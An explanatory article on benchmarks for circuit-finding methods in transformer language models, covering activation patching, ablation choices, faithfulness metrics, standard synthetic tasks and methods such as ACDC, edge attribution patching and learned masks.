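# Benchmarks for testing circuit-finding methods in transformers

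## Circuits and what a test of a circuit-finding method measures

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining its internal activity. Most of this work on language models studies one behaviour at a time. Researchers pick something narrow that a model does reliably, such as finishing a sentence with the right one of two names, and look for the part of the network responsible, which they call a circuit. Finding the early circuits took extensive manual experimentation, and researchers have since written algorithms to do the searching. A benchmark is meant to test whether such an algorithm finds the right circuit.

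### A transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token. At each token position, the model keeps a vector that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer in turn reads it and adds something to it. The logits for the next token come from the final vector at the last position.

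The model's components are its attention heads and MLP layers, which do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. Its query and key weights determine which positions it draws on, and its value weights help determine what it takes from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early circuit research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

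The residual stream is a plain sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, what any component receives is

input to a component = token encoding + outputs of all earlier components.

A head in layer 9 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote unless a layer in between cancels it. Each such connection, from one component's output to a later component's input, is an edge. Because the residual stream is a sum of separate outputs, an experimenter can alter what component A contributes to component B without changing A's contribution to anything else. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. The number is that large partly because the paper's graph gives each head separate query, key and value inputs.

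A circuit is a subgraph, a set of components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. In the best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attributed GPT-2 Small's choice between two names to 26 of its 144 heads. Some circuits are lists of components only. A list of edges is more specific, since two circuits can connect the same heads differently.

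### One patching run

In the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this pattern, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They measured its performance by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour this measure because a component that only makes names more likely in general raises both logits equally, which leaves the difference unchanged.

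Activation patching shows which components the choice depends on. An activation is the output that a component computes on a particular prompt, and patching replaces it with the output that the same component computes on a different prompt. For one head, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the logit difference, Mary minus John.
2. Run it on a counterfactual input, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John". Store the output of every component.
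3. Run the original prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, substitute the output stored in step 2, and let all later components compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Read the logit difference again. If it has dropped, the head was carrying something that differs between the two sentences and that the answer depends on.

For a nearly identical pair of sentences, about a bag and some shops, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* reports a logit difference of 3.34 in favour of Mary on one and 3.20 in favour of John on the other. Counted as Mary minus John, the two unpatched runs are at 3.34 and −3.20, which is a gap of 6.54. If patching a head lowered the first figure to 1.70, the patch would have covered 1.64 of that gap, or about a quarter of the way from one answer to the other.

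Researchers repeat the run for every head and look for the ones that stand out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, did this over 500 prompts and flagged any head whose effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they flagged belonged to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described, but they flagged only one of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output. Patching heads one at a time is a good way to start looking for a circuit, but this result suggests it won't reliably find every head.

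Zhang and Nanda patched in the opposite direction, from the original prompt into the counterfactual one, and looked for what restored the answer instead of what broke it. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with a component C that fires only if A and B both do. Breaking either A or B breaks C, so the breaking direction finds both. Restoring only one of them doesn't restore C, so the restoring direction misses both. If C needs only one of A and B, restoring finds both and breaking finds neither.

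Patching also misses whatever the two prompts have in common. Both sentences about the apple call for a name, so a component that registers "a name comes next" has much the same output on each, and swapping it changes little. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda makes this point about his own experiment on a similar pair, in which he patched the residual stream one layer and position at a time. The information that determines the answer stayed at the second occurrence of the subject's name until layers 7 and 8, then moved to the final position. This result shows where the model carried the information about which name was repeated, but not how it recognised the kind of sentence it was processing.

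### Three ways to remove a signal

To test a whole circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Switching off a signal is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it.

Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a transformer, and later components may depend on an earlier one's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over some set of prompts. Averaging removes what varies across those prompts but keeps what is constant, so the choice of prompts matters. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over ordinary sentences of the Mary-and-John type would have preserved the fact that one name appears twice, since that is true of all of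 them.

Resampling ablation replaces the component's output with its output on one other prompt. The patching run above was a resampling ablation of a single head. The advantage of this method is that it substitutes values the model does produce, whereas zeros and averages can push the network into states that no input would cause. Conmy and colleagues cite this argument from earlier work, but say they chose resampling because more interpretability projects had used it.

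All three ablations disturb the circuit itself. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that the components inside a circuit keep computing during the test, but with some of their inputs replaced. The circuit therefore runs under conditions that never occur in the intact model. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

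### No answer key

According to Conmy and colleagues, a circuit-finding method should find the subgraph that implements the behaviour and leave out components that play no part in it. Checking either directly would require knowing the true circuit, which nobody knows for an ordinary trained model, because training adjusts millions or billions of weights and leaves no record of which ones serve which purpose. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that a procedure for checking circuits would itself need to be checked against the same missing true circuits. There may not even be a single true circuit for a task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits from the same model for the same task that differed in structure and worked interchangeably.

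Researchers have four substitutes for the missing answer.

- They compare the method's circuit with one that people traced by hand. This works on real language models, but the reference is only as good as the people who made it. Conmy and colleagues, who scored their own algorithm this way, concede that such circuits probably include needless edges and omit important ones.
- They build a model around a circuit chosen in advance, either by compiling a program directly into transformer weights or by training a network to follow a given design. The answer is then known. The doubt is whether the model resembles an ordinary one: Gupta and colleagues note that in compiled transformers most weights and activations are zero.
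- They predict the effects of interventions. Someone who thinks that certain heads carry the identity of the repeated name should expect the answer to flip to "John" when those heads receive their activations from the counterfactual sentence above. If the activations come from a sentence that differs only in having a pear for the apple, the answer should stay "Mary". Components that pass such tests have the predicted role, whether or not anyone knows the rest of the circuit.
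- They measure faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. This needs no reference circuit and no theory of what the parts do, so it is available for any model and any behaviour.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues computed faithfulness as the gap between the full model's average logit difference and the circuit's. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Other researchers compare the entire output distribution, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

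Some heads in GPT-2 Small lower the correct name's logit. A circuit that leaves them out can match or exceed the full model's logit difference while missing part of the mechanism. The KL divergence penalises departures from the full model's output in either direction but, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, it also registers changes unrelated to the task.

A circuit can get a high faithfulness score by including more of the model than it needs. The whole model, taken as a circuit, is perfectly faithful. Comparisons therefore have to account for circuit size, either by matching the number of edges or by scoring circuits at a range of sizes.

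A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while leaving things out. If a model contains two separate mechanisms that can each do the same job, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but describes half of what is there. In practice, when Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little took over. A smaller version of their circuit, without these backup heads and the heads that reduce the logit difference, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It was therefore more faithful than the fuller circuit, which missed by 0.46.

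Wang and colleagues introduced the completeness criterion to detect mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model when the same components are removed from both. If the model has two interchangeable mechanisms and the circuit includes only one, removing that one stops the circuit from working but not the model, which exposes the omission. The test is demanding because there are so many sets of components to try. Their circuit did well on randomly chosen sets, but a search for damaging sets found cases where the logit differences of the circuit and the model were as much as 3.09 apart, which is nearly as large as the original logit difference.

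A minimal circuit has no unnecessary components. For each component, removing it affects performance once some set of other components has also been removed. The definition includes this condition because a backup component can appear useless until the component it backs up is gone. Every head in the 26-head circuit passed this test, though for some the effect was as small as 1% of the original logit difference.

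### Scoring against a reference circuit

If there is a reference circuit, either traced or built in, a method can be scored as a classifier. Each edge of the model is either in the reference (true) or not (false), and the method either keeps it or drops it. The true-positive rate is the share of true edges that the method keeps, and the false-positive rate is the share of false edges that it keeps.

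Most methods can produce circuits of any size, depending on a user-set threshold, and loosening the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates. A single pair of rates therefore depends on the threshold as much as on the method. The usual remedy is to plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all thresholds and take the area under this receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a method that ranks the edges, the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

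Consider a graph of ten edges, three of them true, which a method ranks from most to least important as T F T F F T F F F F. Four possible cut-offs give these rates:

| Edges kept | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0/7 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 3/3 | 3/7 |
| 10 | 3/3 | 7/7 |

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one true and one false edge in which the true edge ranks higher. Three true and seven false edges make 21 such pairs. The true edge in first place outranks all seven false ones, the one in third place outranks six, and the one in sixth place outranks four. The true edge therefore ranks higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

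In a real model, false edges vastly outnumber true ones, so a high AUROC can make a method look better than it is. The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues used for the Mary-and-John task contains 1,041 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. A method with a false-positive rate of just 1% would still put about 310 wrong edges into its circuit. A method also scores lower for correctly ranking an edge highly if the people who traced the reference circuit missed that edge.

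## How a synthetic task isolates one behaviour

Researchers looking for the circuit behind a behaviour in practice define that behaviour by a set of prompts. They usually generate the prompts from a fixed pattern rather than take them from natural text, where a name or a number can be predictable for several reasons at once. With a fixed pattern, they know what the right answer depends on and can change that one thing.

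### The parts of a task

Conmy and colleagues define a task by two matched sets of prompts. The model's predictions follow a clear pattern on one set but not on the other. A task also needs a metric, and researchers have to check that the model can do the task. The greater-than task illustrates how much thought each part takes.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 Small compares two numbers. A program generated prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two digits above 32 would sensibly complete. It filled a sentence template with a century, a start year and one of 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war". GPT-2's tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32" but keeps 1700 as a single token. Training therefore never taught the model to predict "00" after "17", so Hanna and colleagues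 excluded years like 1700.

Each prompt has a counterfactual that replaces the last two digits of the start year with 01. Both prompts require a two-digit ending in the same century and differ only in the number that the answer must exceed, so patching doesn't affect whatever handles the shared part of the task. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours endings above 32 will favour endings above 01 when it receives its activation from the counterfactual. This pushes the model towards wrong answers such as 15.

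In the Mary-and-John task the metric compares one right name with one wrong one. Here there are dozens of right answers, so Hanna and colleagues used a probability difference:

probability difference = total probability of endings above the start year − total probability of the other endings.

GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. This score alone doesn't show that the model compares years, because a model that always answered 99 would score 100%. A second measure, cutoff sharpness, addresses this by subtracting the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. For a model that always answers 99, the result is zero at almost every start year. GPT-2 Small averaged 6.0%, so its answers depend on the start year.

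The logit difference can also mislead. In a run on the counterfactual prompt, the model strongly favours the name that is wrong for the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patch that only damages the model will weaken this preference, which raises the logit difference as if the patch had restored the right answer. They recommend checking the logits of the two names separately.

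### What the counterfactual picks out

Patching traces only what differs between two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual largely determines which behaviour an experiment tests. For example, if only the names change in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", patching traces only the effects of changing the names.

| Change | Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the original |
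|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mary, John, John | Mary | |
| Swap the two names throughout | John, Mary, Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
| Swap them in the opening clause only | John, Mary, John | Mary | The answer's position, but not which name it is |
| Change only the third name to Mary | Mary, John, Mary | John | Both the answer and its position |
| Change only the third name to a random one | Mary, John, Bob | None | Whether any name appears twice |

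Swapping the names throughout the sentence identifies components that carry a name's identity. It misses a head whose output encodes only that the repeated name came second, because this is true of both the original and the swapped sentence.

Swapping the names in the opening clause exposes such a head, even though the right answer is Mary either way. If an experimenter patches in only that head's output from the swapped sentence, it marks the first name as the repeated one. The rest of the model is still processing the original sentence, in which the first name is Mary, so the model should avoid Mary and answer John.

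With Bob as the third name, no name appears twice and nothing singles out John as the wrong answer. Patching from this sentence identifies the components that detect the repetition and those that act on it. The opening clause still supplies Mary and John. Using three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did, removes that information too. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that replacing a name with a random one turns the task into choosing the indirect object over a random name, rather than simply producing the indirect object.

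None of these contrasts shows how the model knows that a name comes next, and the experimenter decides whether that knowledge is part of the task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recommend zero ablation for experimenters who want the circuit to include that knowledge, because zeroing also removes information that the prompts share. They recommend mean ablation for studying only how the model chooses between names. They conclude that a task can't be separated from the ablation used to study it.

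Two methods that use different counterfactuals search for different circuits, so their benchmark scores may differ for that reason alone. Mueller and colleagues therefore fix the counterfactuals for every prompt in advance. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest small changes to the prompt for exploration, since these narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they want prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

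### The standard behaviours

The same few behaviours recur throughout the literature, partly because researchers can compare a new method with earlier work on them.

| Behaviour | Example prompt | Answer | Operation to isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object identification | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | Choose the name that appears once |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 | Compare two numbers |
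| Docstring completion | A Python function followed by a partial list of its arguments | The next argument | Find the current place in an earlier list |
| Induction | "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" | ley | Find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it |
| Sequence copying | "plum seven coat river plum seven coat" | river | Do the same without help from meaning |
| Acronym prediction | "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" | O | Find the right word and give its initial |
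| Two-digit arithmetic | "The sum of 27 and 64 is:" | 91 | Add |
| Colour questions | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered options | The letter beside "brown" | Match an option and return its letter |

A docstring describes a function inside the code itself, and in one common format each argument gets a line beginning ":param". The example that Conmy and colleagues use starts with `def f(self, files, obj, state, size, shape, option)`. Its docstring already describes "state" and "size", and the model has to predict the argument after a third ":param", which should be "shape". The extra arguments make the task harder to solve by a shortcut. If the function took only "state", "size" and "shape", a model could count lines and return the third argument, or return the only one without a description. With the extra arguments, the third argument is "obj", and several arguments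 have no description. The reliable way to get the answer is to find "size" in the function's first line and return the argument after it.

Induction is a simpler form of the same kind of lookup. A model trained on enough text about Harry Potter might complete the surname in the Dursley prompt from memory, so the prompt doesn't test induction alone. Repeating an arbitrary sequence removes that possibility. Copying a whole token doesn't work for acronyms, because the model has to find the right word and produce only its first letter. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) applies an existing circuit-finding technique to this behaviour.

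In arithmetic, the counterfactual can isolate one step of the sum. Mueller and colleagues provide counterfactuals with two new random numbers, and others that change one digit or one carry. For example, changing 27 + 64 to 21 + 60 keeps the tens digits the same but removes the carry from the ones column. Patching between these two sums should therefore identify components that handle the ones digits or the carry, but not those that only read the tens digits.

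The colour questions separate the skill of answering a multiple-choice question from knowledge of the subject. Researchers can trace both the content of the correct option and the symbol beside it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, uses one counterfactual that changes the correct symbol and another that changes the correct content. Variable-binding tasks, in which a model must track which value belongs to which name, require similar but more elaborate prompts.

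### Ruling out easier routes to the answer

Single-token names make scoring simple, because one logit represents the whole answer. They also keep the two prompts aligned. If a replacement name took up two tokens, every later word would shift by one position, and a patch at "gave" might insert the activation for "John". Mueller and colleagues checked that each of their names is a single token in every model they test. Llama and GPT-2 also treat a short numerical answer as one token, but Gemma and Qwen split it into digits, so the benchmark excludes those two models from its circuit comparison on arithmetic.

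Using several templates guards against finding a circuit that fits only one wording. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 for the indirect-object task, and Mueller and colleagues use 43. The order of the names in the opening clause must also vary, or a model could get every answer right by always returning the first name. Varied templates complicate mean ablation because the fifth token may be a verb in one template and a name in another. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged only over sentences from the same template.

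All 43 templates are variations on one scene, in which somebody gives something to somebody else. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note that researchers usually find a circuit with one narrow prompt format, so it is unclear whether the model uses the same components when the format changes.

Held-out names test a more limited kind of generalisation. Mueller and colleagues split their 166 first names, 319 objects and 247 places into separate training, validation and test groups. One test set is private and contains names and objects absent from the public training and test sets. A circuit with components specific to certain names should lose some of its advantage on this private set.

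Putting the answer in the prompt is meant to make stored knowledge unnecessary. The colour questions do this by stating the colour first, but the benchmark's results suggest that stored knowledge can still interfere. Llama-3.1 8B correctly answered 92% of the original questions, which are about objects with a typical colour, such as pink salmon. Accuracy fell to 72% when the prompt gave the object a different colour, and to 70% when it kept the colour but changed the object, as in "A banana is pink". When both changed, as in "A banana is yellow", accuracy was 96%. The test set has only 50 questions, but the most likely explanation is that Llama sometimes answers from stored knowledge about the object instead of from the prompt. Gemma and Qwen show little or no such drop.

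### Which models can do which tasks

If a model can't do a task, it has no circuit for that task, and patching will at best locate whatever produces the wrong answers. Mueller and colleagues therefore report how often each of their four models ranks the right answer above every other possible output. The oldest is GPT-2 Small, and the others are open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

| Model | Indirect objects | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction |
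|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports a competition held on the benchmark, gives 75% as the cut-off for including a model on a task. Of the tasks in the table, GPT-2 Small therefore qualifies only for indirect objects. Format alone doesn't explain its failure on colour questions, because it scored 0.30 when Mueller and colleagues counted only its preference among the four letters, and guessing would give 0.25.

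Llama scores 0.71 on indirect objects, which is below the cut-off, but the benchmark still tests it on that task. This is probably because all four models score 1.00 under the other scoring method, which compares only the two names in the sentence. Llama's errors must therefore be cases where it continued the sentence with something other than either name. It always gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, and the logit difference measures that gap.

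An accuracy figure depends on the prompts and the scoring rule as well as on the model. On the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The benchmark gives 92% for the same model, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% from its own run.

The check should also cover the counterfactuals. Qwen answers every original colour question correctly, but only 52% when random letters such as E, Z, F and L replace A to D. About half of the activations patched in from those runs therefore come from wrong answers. In the part of the benchmark that tests predicted effects of interventions, Mueller and colleagues discard any example where the model fails on either prompt.

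### The algorithm is left open

A well-designed task determines the correct answers, but a model can reach them in more than one way. Wang and colleagues give two rules for the indirect-object task. The first is to return the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. The second, which they use to describe GPT-2 Small's circuit, is to list the names, drop any that appear twice and return what is left. The two rules agree on every prompt in their dataset. They would give different results on "Mary and John went out. Mary was tired. John gave an apple to", where the first rule returns "Mary" and the second returns nothing because both names appear twice.

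Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, shows how different the mechanisms can be. He reduced the task to bare symbols. Each input has a start marker, three names and a marker that signals the model to answer. For the names "John Mary Mary", the answer is "John". With six names to choose from, there are 60 possible sequences. He trained tiny transformers on these sequences from scratch, with no MLP layers and a residual stream eight numbers wide.

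A model with one layer and one head failed. It spread its attention about evenly over the names and gave each of the two candidates a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in the same single layer got every sequence right, although it had no more parameters, because each head was half the size. Adhikari found that the two heads had divided the work. One attends to the two opening names and adds them together. The other attends to the third name and to the name that isn't repeated, and its output is close to the difference between the right name and the wrong one. Writing c for the vector that favours the correct name and w for the one that favours the wrong name, the residual stream receives roughly

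(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c.

The wrong name approximately cancels out, which is enough for perfect accuracy. The cancellation is not exact because the second head's output also has a component along c + w.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and it solved the task in yet another way, with the second head using the first head's output. Accuracy fell by about 100% when he removed the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, by about 93% when he removed it from the input to the values, and by about 27% when he removed it from the input to the keys. The paper's abstract attributes this model's success mainly to queries and keys, but by these figures the values matter far more than the keys.

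Models can therefore solve the same task by computing a sum and a difference side by side, by using a two-step process, or by using the much longer chain of heads in GPT-2 Small. A researcher could not tell from the prompts which of these to expect. Adhikari suggests that circuits in large models may be more complicated than a task requires because those models learn so many tasks at once. His experiment is weak evidence for that, because his model never has to recognise a name or read a sentence, and every training batch contained all 60 sequences, which left no unseen ones for testing. He leaves open how varied the sentences would have to be before the model needed more than two heads.

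## How the main circuit-finding methods work

A circuit-finding method determines how much each edge matters to a task and then selects which edges to keep. Some methods measure an edge's effect by patching it, and others estimate the effect from gradients. A third group trains a mask over the whole network, and one method, information flow routes, only compares vectors within a single run.

### Exact edge patching

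The most direct approach is to patch every edge separately. For the edge from component u to a later component v, only v receives u's output on the counterfactual input, and all other components still receive its usual output. The score is

effect of the edge = metric with the edge patched − metric on the original prompt.

Path patching, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, applies the same idea to a longer path through the model.

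Exact edge patching needs one run of the model per edge, plus one run on each of the two unpatched prompts. That is about 32,000 runs for GPT-2 Small and 3.9 million for CodeLlama-13B, a larger model for writing code. Mueller and colleagues, who left out any method that took over a week, ran exact edge patching on only the two smallest of their four language models.

One simple way to turn the scores into a circuit is to keep the n highest-scoring edges, but this can leave a head with no path to the output. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid this with a greedy search that starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a component already in the circuit. They rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, because ranking by signed score would discard components that lower the correct answer's logit.

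Exact patching has no approximation error for a single edge, but it tests each edge with the rest of the model intact. The effect of removing thousands of edges together can be quite different from the sum of their separate effects.

### ACDC

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, also patches one edge at a time. The difference is that it leaves unimportant edges patched while it tests the others. It works as follows:

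1. Run the model on the counterfactual inputs and store every component's output. Take the full model as the starting circuit.
2. Visit the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time. Patch the edge, with all previously removed edges still patched, and compute the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
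5. When no components remain, return the surviving edges.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.01 and the current circuit has a divergence of 0.050. If removing an edge raises the divergence to 0.056, the increase is 0.006, so the edge is removed and 0.056 becomes the new baseline. If removing the next edge raises it to 0.075, the increase is 0.019, so that edge is kept. The threshold applies only to each removal separately, so a hundred removals that each add 0.009 would raise the divergence by 0.9.

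ACDC needs about one run per edge and must repeat the whole search for each new threshold. A method that scores edges can produce circuits of every size from one set of scores. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) state in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the computation ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. This seems wrong, since the algorithm tests each edge once and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

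The choice of KL divergence matters because a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's. When Conmy and colleagues ran an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on the Mary-and-John task, the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within one run, while the full model's was 3.55. If the goal is to match the full model, a component that raises the logit difference looks useful when the circuit's value is below 3.55 and harmful when it is above.

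ACDC's result can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges into a component. By default, it goes from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones within a layer. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. Syed and colleagues developed it from attribution patching, Nanda's gradient-based approximation to activation patching.

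Let e be the vector that an edge carries on the original prompt, e′ the vector it carries on the counterfactual input, and L the metric as a function of that vector. The exact effect of patching is L(e′) − L(e). A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line near e:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e

The estimated effect is therefore

EAP score = (e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e,

which is the change in activation times the gradient of the metric. The dot means that matching entries of the two vectors are multiplied and the products added. If the activation changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

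This takes two forward passes, one on each prompt, and one backward pass on the original prompt. One backward pass is enough because v receives only the sum of the earlier outputs. Changing any term changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges into v share one gradient. The backward pass computes this gradient for every component, and each edge then requires only a dot product.

The same estimate can be made for a whole component by taking the gradient at the component's output. Conmy and colleagues adapted an older pruning method, the head importance score for pruning (HISP), into nearly the same calculation.

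EAP's estimates can be far from the exact effects. In the small model used for docstring completion, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the edges with the largest errors, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the activation moved towards its counterfactual value, so extrapolating in a straight line from the starting point overestimated the effect. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

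### Flat gradients and integrated gradients

The opposite error occurs when the metric is flat at the original activation but changes further away. Suppose an edge carries the number 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and the metric is the smaller of that number and 1. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But a number slightly above or below 3 would still give a metric of 1, so the gradient and the EAP score are both zero.

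If the metric is KL divergence, EAP gives every edge a score of zero. The divergence between the unpatched model and itself is at its minimum, zero, so all its gradients there are zero. EAP therefore needs another metric, such as the logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, an existing technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to an output. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original. In the example, five equally spaced steps put the activation at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.2. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives −0.6, much closer to the true effect of −1. With more steps, the average approaches one third and the score approaches −1.

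There are two main versions of EAP-IG, which differ in what they blend.

The input version blends the token encodings of the two prompts. It runs the model on each blend and takes the gradient at v's input:

EAP-IG score = (change in u's output) · (average gradient at v's input over m blends).

The blends don't correspond to any text, but the model can process them because it works on vectors. With m = 1, the only blend is the original prompt, and the method reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which requires five forward and backward passes and so about five times as much compute as EAP. KL divergence now works as the metric, because its gradient is generally not zero on a blend.

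The activation version, which Marks and colleagues developed for circuits made of finer-grained features, blends the outputs of components inside the model. It has to treat each layer separately because changing an early layer also changes what later layers compute. The number of passes is therefore proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so using five steps takes at least 60 passes.

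Even with averaging, the input version is approximate, because changing the input changes every activation in the network, whereas patching an edge changes only one connection. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated better than EAP's with the exact effects, but its errors weren't consistently smaller. Both methods' errors were much larger than the difference in error between the methods.

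Other variants take the gradients at different points. The simplest averages the gradients on the two real prompts and doesn't use the blends. EAP-GP, which Seth and colleagues describe, replaces the straight path between the prompts with one that adapts to the model, and needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a second-order correction to the linear approximation.

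### Learned masks

Gradient scores still treat each edge separately. Mask-based methods instead train all the keep-or-remove decisions together. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge or component a mask value z between 0 and 1. For masks on edges, the input to component v becomes

sum over earlier components u of [z × u's current output + (1 − z) × u's counterfactual output].

A value of 1 keeps the edge and a value of 0 patches it completely. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values to minimise

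KL divergence from the full model + λ × size of the circuit.

The first term rewards fidelity to the full model and the second rewards sparsity. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, a cut-off turns the mask values into a definite circuit. The compute required depends mainly on the number of training steps, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass.

**Subnetwork probing** puts the masks on components. It was originally used to find the parts of a model that hold linguistic information, which a small classifier, or probe, read out. Conmy and colleagues removed the probe, used KL divergence as the training objective, and blended in counterfactual activations instead of zeros. The method can't drop individual edges, so the resulting circuit contains every edge between the components that remain.

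**Edge pruning**, introduced in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), puts a mask on every edge. Each component may then receive a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model has to store those outputs separately instead of as one running sum, which takes more memory. Bhaskar and colleagues needed 32 high-end GPUs for CodeLlama-13B.

Bhaskar and colleagues draw the mask values at random during training from a distribution between −0.1 and 1.1, then clip them to the range 0 to 1, so many values are exactly 0 or 1. A penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during training. Very small circuits were hard to reach with masks on edges alone, so they added a second set of masks that can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once.

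On GPT-2 Small, with 200 examples of the Mary-and-John task, EAP took 21 seconds, edge pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours. With 100,000 examples, EAP took 3.4 hours and edge pruning only 51 minutes, because EAP has to process every example, while edge pruning ran for the same number of training steps as before.

**Uniform gradient sampling** comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. It learns a probability θ that each edge belongs to the circuit. At each training step it draws a mask value for the edge, as Mueller and colleagues set out:

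- with probability w = θ(1 − θ), a random number between 0 and 1;
- with probability θ − w/2, exactly 1;
- with probability 1 − θ − w/2, exactly 0.

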